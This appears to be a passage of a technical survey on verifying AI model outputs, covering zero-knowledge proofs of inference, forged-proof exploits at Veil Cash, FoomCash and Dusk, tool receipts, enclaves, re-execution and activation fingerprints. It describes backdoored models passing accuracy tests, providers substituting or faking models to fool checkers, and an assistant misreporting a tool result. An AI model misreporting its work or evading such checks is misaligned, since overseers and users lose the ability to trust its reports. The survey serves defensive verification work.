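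Fresh test data may be harder to supply than computing power. The provider sees the test examples to run the model on them, so the auditor can't safely use them again. Luck and colleagues suggest that auditors collect new data for every audit, hide the data from the provider with secure multiparty computation, or keep testing the model on customers' queries. They think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a known public data set, and most published benchmarks are public.

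The receiving agent usually isn't present at the audit, so it has to trust the auditor to label the examples correctly and keep them secret until the provider commits to the model. It also has to consider whether the examples resemble its own requests. A certificate based on dental claims is weak evidence of a model's accuracy on surgical claims, however many samples the auditor drew.

### What a proof over hidden weights leaves open

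A proof over hidden weights shows that some committed weights satisfy the equations, but not that those weights are good, large or honestly trained.

An accuracy certificate based on fresh data shows only whether the weights are good on average. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) note in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that a model can score well on test data and still contain a backdoor, which changes its behavior when a particular trigger appears. A sample of 1,000 claims would probably miss a rare trigger, just as a random audit of a provider's responses would probably miss a single false one. Even if the sample included the trigger, one wrong answer would barely change the score.

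Gong and colleagues showed in 2026 that a valid proof of inference doesn't establish how much computation the provider spent. This matters to a customer who pays according to the size of the model, but less to one who only needs accurate answers.

Proving honest training takes far more computation than proving a test score. For VGG-11, an image model that is tiny by current standards, Tan and colleagues estimate that proving every training step would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They propose proving the model's directional sharpness instead, which took 88.87 minutes. Directional sharpness is how much the model's error on its training data rises after each of a series of small changes to the finished weights. Models whose error stays stable tend to do better on new data. In their experiments, the measure also flagged backdoored models that had passed an accuracy test.

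Both kinds of proof assume that the training data is authentic. Tan and colleagues exclude a provider that can forge its data, which is the kind of provider Luck and colleagues consider. One possible remedy is for every person in the data set to sign their own record, so the provider can prove that each record has a valid signature from a different person. Luck and colleagues suggest this for privacy certificates but leave an efficient design to future work. Their template doesn't help with these certificates because the property depends on the training data and not on test answers.

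### Public weights and registries of commitments

Publishing the weights removes much of the uncertainty. Anyone can then check the commitment against the published file, examine the model's structure, and test the model on their own fresh data as often as they like, without the developer's help. Gong and colleagues limit their result to private weights for which the verifier has no reference model. If a customer still wants a proof of accuracy, it no longer has to be zero-knowledge, so checking it takes less computation.

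Even when the weights are public, the auditor has to draw the test data after they are fixed, because the developer may have tuned the model to an older test.

For private weights, a trusted registry of commitments could do part of this work. The clinic's agent would look up the commitment from the insurer's proof and find the model's name, the auditor's signature and the result of the audit. To be useful, an entry would also need to state:

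- which property the auditor tested, with the threshold and the number of samples
- what population the samples came from
- when the provider committed and when the auditor drew the samples
- how many earlier attempts failed.

Such a registry would let the agent reject a model that nobody has tested, or one whose test data was public before the commitment. The agent would have to trust the registry's operator and the auditors, but it wouldn't need to see the weights. The registry could also record what an auditor learned by inspecting the weights in confidence, such as the model's real size, which the agent can't learn from the proofs.

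Entries would need an expiry date, because a proof of inference still verifies years after the audit, when clinics may be sending quite different claims. If the insurer retrains its model, even slightly, the weights no longer match the commitment, so the new version needs its own audit with new data.

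## Verifiers that accepted forged proofs

In February 2026, two blockchain services lost money because their verifiers accepted false statements. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. They differ from an accuracy certificate based on known test data, which is misleading even though the statement it proves is true.

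Both services used proofs to keep payments private. A user pays into a shared pool and later withdraws to a new address, with a proof that the withdrawal matches some earlier deposit. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit, and it stops a stranger from taking the money.

### Veil Cash and FoomCash

Around February 20, someone who had deposited nothing emptied one of Veil Cash's pools, taking 2.9 ETH (about $5,000) through 29 withdrawals in a single transaction. Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) reports that the attacker later returned all the money and that Decurity, a security firm, moved the remaining pools to safety.

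The same error cost FoomCash, a private lottery on Ethereum and the related network Base, far more on February 26. The figures in Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) add up to $2.26 million:

| What happened to the money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Decurity took it on Ethereum and returned it | $1,840,000 |
| Decurity received it as a fee | $100,000 |
| A researcher took it on Base and kept it as a bounty | $320,000 |

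Other estimates of the loss are lower. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) gives an early total of about $1.6 million, and zkSecurity gives about $1.5 million. The stolen funds were in FoomCash's own token, which probably explains much of the difference.

zkSecurity describes the FoomCash withdrawals as a friendly rescue, but the researcher on Base was a member of its own team. FoomCash had publicly offered tokens worth about $500,000 to anyone whose code could take them. According to Rekt, it then asked for 90% of the money back before giving way. The offer had been open since June 2025, so a broken verifier guarded a public prize for eight months before anyone claimed it. A long period without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

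### The two parameters in the Groth16 check

Both services used Groth16, whose proofs consist of three points on an elliptic curve: A, B and C. The verifier accepts a proof if

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(S, γ) · e(C, δ)

Here e is a *pairing*, a function that combines two points into one value so that e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab). The verifier computes S from the public statement, which includes the recipient's address. The points α, β, γ and δ come from the trusted setup and belong to the *verification key*, the public data a verifier needs for a particular circuit.

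The term with γ ties the proof to the statement, and the term with δ ties it to the witness, in this case the secret details of a deposit. For this to work, γ and δ must be independent random points. If they are equal, the last two terms merge:

e(S, γ) · e(C, γ) = e(S + C, γ)

The verifier then checks only the sum of the two parts, so a false value in one could hide an error in the other. It could therefore accept a withdrawal that has no matching deposit.

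The setup has two phases. The first generates parameters that many circuits can share. In the second, which is specific to one circuit, each participant multiplies δ by a secret random number and then destroys the number. One honest participant is enough to make the result secure. Both services used snarkjs, software that starts the second phase with γ and δ set to the same standard point as a placeholder. Neither service ran the step that changes δ.

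A trusted setup normally fails because somebody keeps a secret number. Here the number was effectively 1, which anyone could see from the verification key. The key still worked for honest users, so ordinary tests did not reveal the problem.

Comparing two values in the key would have exposed the error, but nobody had the job of doing it. Rekt reports that Pashov Audit Group had audited Veil Cash, but the verifier was out of scope. zkSecurity admits that the same could have happened to its own clients, since it often doesn't see how they deploy their code. An audit can cover the setup, however. Consensys' *Linea Plonk Verifier* (2023) rated a system's parameters a critical problem because a single party had generated them.

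After the thefts, the security company Dedaub searched many Ethereum-type networks for verifiers with the same fault and found none with significant recent activity or funds.

### Proof values that the verifier didn't check

The services deployed sound verification software incorrectly. At Dusk, a blockchain with private payments, the verifier's code itself contained an error.

Dusk uses PLONK, a proof system that writes every step of a circuit in one general form and uses public numbers called *selectors* to switch parts of it on and off. In a simplified version, each row has to satisfy

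c = m·(a·b) + s·(a + b)

The row multiplies a and b when m = 1 and s = 0, and adds them when m = 0 and s = 1. For a = 25 and b = 20, c must be 500 in the first case and 45 in the second. A prover who could set s to 2 in the second case could pass off 90 as the sum.

Dusk's verifier held commitments to the selectors, which are part of the circuit. It also needed the selectors' values at a random point, and it took four of these from the prover. Sheoran and Wik explain in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* that the verifier never checked the four values against the commitments. A prover could choose values that made the final equation balance, and then none of the circuit's rules applied. On a private test network, Sheoran and Wik created 2,000 DUSK tokens from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to an honest wallet.

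They reported the flaw on February 13, 2026, and Dusk fixed the code the next day. Several audits had missed it, including one of the PLONK library in December 2023. Sheoran and Wik think the reviewers relied on the textbook design, in which selectors belong to the verifier, and so didn't notice that this version accepted them from the prover.

OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes a related error in six other systems, most of them zkVMs: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each left some value out of the Fiat-Shamir hash, which allows the same kind of forgery as leaving y out of the hash in a Schnorr proof. OtterSec set up a public exercise in which participants try to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, though none exists.

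The fix took one or two lines of code in each system. Four of the teams made it within a week of the report, but Expander's team took about three months and Ceno's about four.

The mistake was already well known. In 2022, Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* reported it in seven code libraries, including snarkjs and an earlier version of Dusk's PLONK. In Bulletproofs, the system behind the fast version of the order check, the error came from the original academic paper, which has since been corrected.

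OtterSec gives several reasons why developers keep leaving required values out of the hash. Papers usually describe a live verifier and don't list what the hash has to include. In a system made of several modules, the author of each may assume that another module adds the value. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to hash less. Tests rarely catch the mistake, because they run an honest prover, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a successful forgery.

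### When the circuit can calculate its own challenge

A verifier can accept a false statement even if its programmers implement the published protocol exactly. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed this for the GKR protocol combined with Fiat-Shamir hashing. DeepProve, Expander and Ceno build on GKR.

The Fiat-Shamir security argument assumes an idealised random function, which a circuit can't contain. Real systems use a hash function instead, which is a short program that a circuit can run. A circuit that runs the hash function can calculate the challenge the verifier will use and adjust its outputs to match.

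Suppose a circuit has two outputs, and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier treats the outputs as points on a straight line, the first at position 0 and the second at position 1. It compares this line with the claimed line at a random position r. A circuit that can calculate r can output r and r − 1. If r = 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and the line through them falls to 0 at position 5. The claimed line is 0 everywhere, so the two lines match at position 5 and the check passes.

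Fiat-Shamir hashing derives r from the prover's commitment to its data, and the circuit can compute that commitment from its own inputs. The attack therefore needs a circuit that contains the hash calculation and has enough layers to complete it.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov also proved a more general result. Given any circuit and any output, they can build a second circuit that behaves identically on every input but lets a prover make an accepted proof of the chosen output. Nobody can tell the two circuits apart by testing them, so someone has to inspect how the circuit works inside.

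Defenders of these provers reply that the attack needs a circuit built for the purpose. A language model's circuit consists mostly of matrix products and table lookups and does not need to calculate the verifier's hash. Designers can also limit the number of layers, or choose a hash that needs more layers than the circuit has.

These replies are convincing for a model with a public architecture, where outsiders can compile the circuit themselves and compare the result. They are less convincing if the provider supplies the circuit and nobody else has examined it. Limiting layers is also hard to combine with recursion, because a circuit that checks an earlier proof has to compute that proof's hashes. The finding is a reason to check who built a circuit, but it doesn't show that existing proofs of inference are false.

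### Missing constraints in model circuits

Even when the verifier and the protocol are sound, a forged proof can pass if the circuit lacks an equation. In 2019, the circuit used by the payment mixer Tornado Cash assigned a value without adding the equation to enforce it. The developers found the error and used it to move the funds before anyone else could.

Circuits for machine learning contain many checks that are easy to overlook because they compute nothing and only rule out false values. For example, after a multiplication, a quantised model uses integer division to scale the result back down. To divide 17 by 5, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 17 = 5q + r. The correct values are q = 3 and r = 2, but q = 1 and r = 12 also satisfy the equation, so the circuit must also check that r is less than 5. Without that check, the prover could choose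 any quotient and pass it to the next layer.

Such checks also slow down proving, and many repeat what other parts of the circuit already guarantee. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, built a tool that removes the unnecessary ones. On circuits from ezkl and zkml, two programs that turn trained models into circuits, it removed an average of 25.5% of the constraints (up to 48.7%), which cut proving time by an average of 33.4% (up to 72.8%).

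The difficulty is that two checks may each be unnecessary but not both. Suppose a circuit requires that

- x + y = 10
- x is between 0 and 10
- y is between 0 and 10.

The tool can remove either range check, because the other one and the sum constraint imply it. If it removed both, x = 14 and y = −4 would pass. The tool records which constraints support each conclusion and removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply that check without circular reasoning.

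Xue and colleagues prove that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would have rejected. But if the original lacks a constraint, so does the smaller one. This is a concern with EZKL because, according to its *Security* page, nobody has audited the software, and a circuit with too few constraints can let a false statement pass.

### A forged proof from the receiving agent's side

Suppose the brokerage's gateway has a flawed verifier, and an attacker submits a $12.5 million order with a forged proof that the order is under the $10 million cap. The gateway returns "allow" and adds a normal entry to the log. Nothing alerts the risk agent, and it can't see that the order is too large because the system is designed to hide the amount.

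Veil Cash and FoomCash could see that their money was gone, but a false statement about a price or a model may leave no visible loss. At Dusk, forged payments would have been hard to tell from real ones even afterward, because the network hides the amounts and the people involved.

If a company stores the proofs themselves, and not only the hashes in the gateway's log, it can rerun them after developers repair a verifier like Dusk's and see which ones fail. An unfinished setup is harder to deal with afterward because the repair changes the verification key. Honest old proofs then fail too, and the original prover would have to make them again.

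### Audits, formal verification and second provers

The errors at Dusk and in OtterSec's six systems suggest a simple audit procedure. Sheoran and Wik recommend listing every value in the proof that the final check uses, and confirming that the verifier either calculates it or ties it to an earlier commitment. A program could do much of this. They also want a shared specification for PLONK verifiers, so that each team doesn't have to work out the details from a paper. Some systems go further and automatically add to the hash every value the prover sends. Binius64 did this but still left out the public inputs, which reach its verifier by a separate route.

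Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgment with a proof that a computer checks. zkSecurity is developing a tool called clean for writing circuits and proving them correct in the proof language Lean. Such a proof could rule out a missing remainder check. It wouldn't have helped Veil Cash or Dusk, because neither failure was in the circuit. For full protection, the formal proof has to cover the verifier people run, and somebody still has to check the verification key.

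A receiving agent can also demand two proofs of the same statement from different proof systems, and accept the statement only if both verify. If each system had a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw and the flaws were unrelated, both would be flawed in 0.25% of cases. The real figure is probably higher, since six teams with separate code made the same kind of mistake. The two systems should therefore have different designs and rely on different mathematical assumptions. Both proofs must refer to the same data. The prover has to generate both proofs, which is easy for a range check that takes milliseconds but a serious burden for a language model's computation.

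### Switching a verifier off

FoomCash had no way to pause withdrawals and nobody monitoring them, according to Rekt. Solana, a large blockchain network, was better prepared. In June 2025, its developers disabled a program for confidential transfers after zkSecurity found that it could accept false proofs. The flaw was in how the program handled either-or proofs, which the slower version of the order check also uses to show that a digit is 0 or 1.

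The need for an off switch became more urgent on December 6, 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation announced that BN254, the elliptic curve that Veil Cash, FoomCash and many other applications use for their proofs, is no longer secure. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reports that the foundation's Justin Drake said users should assume well-resourced attackers can break the curve with existing computers. If they can, a correct circuit, verifier and setup offer no protection, and neither does a second proof on the same curve.

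The foundation hasn't said who found the weakness. The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026) covers an announcement from the day before, in which the two companies said their researchers had found flaws in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Drake expects freely available models to find the same results within months.

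How well an application can respond depends on decisions its developers made years ago. Tornado Cash's contracts can't be changed, so its users can only protect themselves by withdrawing their money, which totaled about $444 million at the time of the announcement. Railgun, a similar service, can be upgraded by a vote within seven days. Drake also reviewed several networks that process transactions for Ethereum and found that all of them had safeguards besides BN254 proofs, such as councils that watch over withdrawals.

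Acting early also makes recovery easier. In November, a group of Zcash developers proposed blocking new deposits into one of the currency's older private pools, which relies on a different pairing curve. CryptoPotato's *Zcash Developers Map Out Response to Possible Cryptographic Breakthrough* explains that the pool's commitments and its users' keys don't depend on pairings. If the network froze the pool before an attack, owners could therefore recover their money later with a new proof system.

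The same separation would help agents. The Proof Gateway's messages name the engine that made each proof, so the governance team could set the gateway to reject proofs from one engine and accept those from another. The Pedersen commitments could stay in use if their curve was still secure. Until a replacement engine was ready, the gateway would have to refuse the affected requests or send them to a person. Whoever can disable an engine can also block honest requests, so the company has to decide in advance who may do so and on what evidence.

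## Signed receipts, enclaves and re-execution instead of proofs

A company needs other evidence while a faulty proof engine is switched off, and many agents can't wait for a proof anyway. In March 2026, Abhinaba Basu argued in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that interactive agents should use tool receipts instead. Basu's system, NABAOS, has the software that runs an agent's tools sign a record of each call, then compares the language model's claims with these records.

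### The argument against proofs

Someone asking an assistant about their email expects an answer within about a second, but zkAgent takes minutes. FlashProve, a newer prover, still takes several seconds.

Basu's main objection, which would apply even if proofs were instant, is that a proof of inference can verify when the model's answer is false. Suppose an email search returns three messages from Alice and the model writes that there are five. The proof verifies because the model did produce "five" from that input. The user then sees a false answer marked as verified, which is worse than a false answer with no mark. Basu adds that people worry about whether their personal assistant's answers are true, and rarely about someone swapping the model behind it.

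The objection is weaker against a proof of the whole run, which also authenticates the search result. A receiving agent could then compare "five" with the three emails and find the mistake. NABAOS catches the error with the same comparison, so the advantage of receipts is that they authenticate the search result in milliseconds.

### From an email search to a checked claim

Suppose the user writes, "Check my email for messages from Alice."

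1. The model requests an email search. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, carries it out and gets three emails.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the search terms and the raw result. It also records the count, 3, and some extracted facts, such as the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update".
3. The runtime uses a secret key to compute an authentication code, HMAC-SHA256(key, ID ‖ tool ‖ input hash ‖ output hash ‖ time). Only someone with the key can compute this code.
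4. The model receives the emails and the receipt's ID, but not the key. It writes "You have 3 emails from Alice" and tags the claim as direct tool output, citing the ID.
5. The verification engine looks up the receipt, checks the code, and compares the claim with the count and the sender.

If the model had never searched, it would have no valid ID to cite.

The tags come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, so the engine checks only that the emails exist and marks the rest for the user as the model's inference. "Alice hasn't written" is a claim of absence, which passes only if the count is zero. Models follow the tagging instructions 85% to 92% of the time, and the engine treats untagged responses as having no evidence.

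The published formula omits the count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the receipt. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change the count from 3 to 5 without the key, and the code would still match. The hash of the raw result would expose the change only if somebody recounted the emails. Adding both fields to the formula would prevent this.

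### Results on 1,800 scenarios

Basu tested NABAOS on 1,800 simulated responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of injected error, with 200 responses for each kind.

| Injected error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact, such as another sender | 89.1% |
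| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Citation of a source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added less than 15 ms per response and wrongly flagged 4% of correct responses. For comparison, asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, wrongly flagged 12% of correct responses, and added three to five seconds.

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which matches the results by language. But the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates in the table, which is 87%. Basu doesn't explain the difference.

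Comparing two numbers is trivial, so when the engine missed wrong counts, the problem was probably in extracting claims from ordinary prose. For example, Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, which sometimes caused errors. Real errors may also be subtler than the injected ones. A summary could misrepresent Alice's emails and still have the right count, sender and subject.

The false alarms matter if errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses contain an error. At the overall rates, NABAOS would catch about 45 of them and flag 38 of the 950 correct responses, so almost half of its warnings would be false. That rate may be acceptable for a warning label, but not for a system that blocks payments automatically.

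### The signing key

If an assistant runs on its owner's computer, the owner controls the key and has no reason to forge receipts. The owner may have a reason when the assistant sends its claim about Alice's emails to another company's agent.

The receiving company has to trust the host, the party that Grigor and colleagues designed VET to guard against. The host has the key, so it can sign a receipt for a search that never took place. NABAOS doesn't protect against a stolen key, and a dishonest host can forge the same receipts as someone who stole it.

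If two companies share the key used for receipts, an auditor or other third party also can't tell which of them wrote a disputed one. Checking a receipt's code requires the same key as making it, so a company that can check receipts can forge them.

Checking a claim may also reveal private data. The receiving agent needs the count and the sender to check "3 emails from Alice", and may need the emails themselves to check what they are about. The hashes in a receipt offer little protection because, like zk-MCP's, they include no random number, so someone can guess the data and check the guess against the hash.

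A public-key signature would fix only the problem with third parties, because anyone could check it but only the host could make it. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), the sender and the receiver both sign a record of each message, so neither can later change it alone. Adding a record takes about 0.45 ms and checking one takes 0.03 ms.

A receiver that doesn't want to trust the host needs a signature from someone else. The email provider could sign its own search result, or a notary could co-sign the session, as in a web proof. To keep the data private, the provider could sign a commitment to the count, and the agent could add a range proof that the count is at least three. Speed isn't a good reason to avoid zero-knowledge proofs for conditions this simple.

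### Running the model in an enclave

Tool receipts don't show which model wrote the text. This matters when a company rents a model from an outside provider. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, in which the outputs of 11 didn't fit the published weights. The receiving company might therefore want evidence that a particular Llama model summarized Alice's emails.

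The provider can run the model in an enclave and send an attestation with the summary. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal et al.) reports that this typically adds only 5% to 10% to the running time. The enclave can also hide the emails from the provider's staff. Receipts could use an enclave too. If the runtime created its signing key inside one, the host couldn't sign false receipts without breaking it.

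The receiver of an enclave's attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could sign a false one. Attackers have also extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses. Many systems produce an attestation only at startup, so it wouldn't reveal later tampering. In a cloud data center, the attestation may depend on the cloud company's software, which outsiders can't always inspect.

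Pal and colleagues propose an extra check that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's signature. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with known values. On small Llama and Qwen models, ordinary hardware differences changed the scores by at most about 11 units in total. The smallest dishonest change, one extra training step, changed them by at least 471. The provider can't tell where the test tokens are, but if it skipped one random token in a 100-token prompt, it would avoid all three test tokens 97% of the time. A second version of the check adds hidden noise to the other tokens to detect this.

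### Running the model again

Anyone with the weights and the original prompt can run the model again and compare the results. But honest runs can differ because of rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one Qwen model on the same prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token.

DiFR measures how large each difference is. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, which determines a random number to add to each token's score. The token with the highest total is chosen. Suppose the model scores "3" at 5.0 and "5" at 4.2, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 4.8, so the model should write "3". If the provider wrote "5", the gap is 0.3. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, when totals are nearly tied, while a different model causes larger and more frequent ones.

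When the provider is honest, over 98% of tokens match exactly. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguishes a model from a version compressed to 4 bits. Smaller changes are harder to detect, especially when the provider and the checker use different processors. The usual score averages over many tokens, so one changed digit in an account number might go unnoticed unless the checker also looks for large gaps at individual tokens.

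The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process the finished text in one pass, which is typically three to five times as fast per token as writing it. But the checker needs Alice's emails and the model's weights. A receiving agent without suitable hardware would have to trust someone else to do the check.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker can often reproduce a run bit for bit. The provider has to record the type of processor, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among processors, and how many requests it processed together at each step. The number of requests changes constantly, but recording it adds only one number per step. Special software can remove the need to record it, though an earlier version reduced throughput by about 20%.

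Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia processors on an ordinary CPU. In one test on a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. This makes random audits feasible without Nvidia hardware. Cankaya's estimates imply that 30 or more server CPUs could check 3,200 typical requests a day for a large model. If the provider had falsified the records of one request in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. A few models can't be reproduced exactly, because their software adds numbers in an order that changes unpredictably.

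Comparing only the finished texts is much less reliable. Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models through their online services and measured the share of characters that matched, position by position. The average ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5, while outputs from different models matched on 11.4% of characters. An early extra word shifts everything after it, which helps explain the low scores. At the best single threshold, the rates of missed model substitutions and false alarms added up to 43 percentage points.

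### Fingerprints of internal activations

The provider can also send a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations in the last layer once for every 32 new tokens. Large activations tend to stay the same on different hardware because rounding affects them less than small ones. TOPLOC encodes their positions and sizes as a 258-byte polynomial.

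The checker runs the model over the finished text and compares the activations. Honest runs on different hardware and software differed in the rough size of at most 28 of the 128 values, and TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint with more than 38 such differences. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67 differences, and using a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the fingerprint took 0.26 ms per token and checking took 81 ms.

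*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text that untrusted computers generated for training a model. Checking the text was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. The organizers could check random batches, reward valid work and penalize false work, so the operators of those computers had a reason to be honest every time.

TOPLOC has difficulty distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic. A more serious problem is that its fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A host could write "You have 5 emails from Alice" itself, run the real model over that sentence, and send a genuine fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe the fingerprint as evidence of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". A provider could also let a cheap model write every reply and use the expensive one only to make fingerprints.

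*VeriLLM* addresses this by also checking which token the model would have output at selected positions. Text from a smaller model should fail this check at several positions. If the model samples at random, the check also needs a shared seed, as in DiFR.

TOPLOC's checker has to run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with random spot checks. The provider commits to every activation. The checker then picks one output value, recomputes it from the values that feed into it, and repeats this with one of those values, chosen at random, until it reaches the input. This cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds, but it reveals some activations and weights. The security argument also relies on experiments in which several natural attacks failed, so a cleverer attack might still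 succeed.

Another version uses two providers, at least one of which must be honest. If the providers disagree, the checker repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, which it can check itself. Finding that step in a computation with a billion steps would take about 30 rounds.

Other tests need only a model's answers, which they compare with known samples, so they work without the provider's help. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) finds that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. The attack works against Model Equality Testing, the method that exposed the 11 Llama services.

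### Proving that two outputs match

Re-execution normally reveals the original text to the checker. Zhou adds a zero-knowledge proof to keep the text private. A replay service runs the model again, and the prover shows, without revealing either text, that the original and replayed outputs match on at least a given share of their characters. For 1,024 characters, the proof takes 174 ms to make and 1.3 ms to check. It is fast because the circuit only compares characters and doesn't include the model.

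The proof doesn't show that the replayed text came from the named model, so the receiver has to trust the replay service. In Zhou's circuit, the original and replayed texts are both secret, and nothing ties them to outside records. A dishonest prover could enter the same invented text twice and get a perfect match. To prevent this, the statement would have to include a hash of the original from the signed record and a hash of the replay signed by the service. The measured circuit has only 19,238 constraints, too few to compute SHA-256 hashes of both texts, so adding them would make the proof take longer.

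A high match score can also hide an important error. "You have 3 emails from Alice" and "You have 5 emails from Alice" agree on 27 of 28 characters, or 96%. To catch this, the receiver would have to require numbers to match exactly, which is possible only if the model's output is reproducible.

Zhou deliberately limits each proof to one chosen auditor, who can't use it to convince anyone else. A third agent would need its own evidence, as it would with a shared-key receipt.

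### Trust, privacy and cost

The costs below come from different models and hardware, so they show only rough differences.

| Method | Whom or what the receiver must trust | What it reveals | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool receipt with a shared key | the host, everyone else with the key, and the tool | the facts needed to check the claim | under 15 ms per response |
| Tool receipt with a public-key signature | the signer and the tool | the same facts | about 0.03 ms to check a signature, plus the comparison |
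| Model in an enclave | the chip's manufacturer, the enclave's security and the approved program | only the output, if the enclave is secure | 5% to 10% more running time |
| Re-execution with a shared seed | whoever runs the check, and the source of the reference weights | the prompt, reply and weights, to the checker | no extra work for the provider; one pass over the text for the checker |
| Activation fingerprint | whoever runs the check, and the provider's claim that the model wrote the text | the prompt, reply, weights and some activations, to the checker | 0.26 ms per token to make; 81 ms to check |
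| Spot checks of activations | experimental evidence that cheating is detectable | some activations and weights | milliseconds for the provider |
| Proof that two outputs match | the replay service, and the link between the proof and the real texts | only that the match is above the threshold | a second run, 174 ms to prove and 1.3 ms to check |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | the proof software and the source of the reference commitment | usually the prompt and reply, but not the weights | with FlashProve, 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time and 17 seconds to check |
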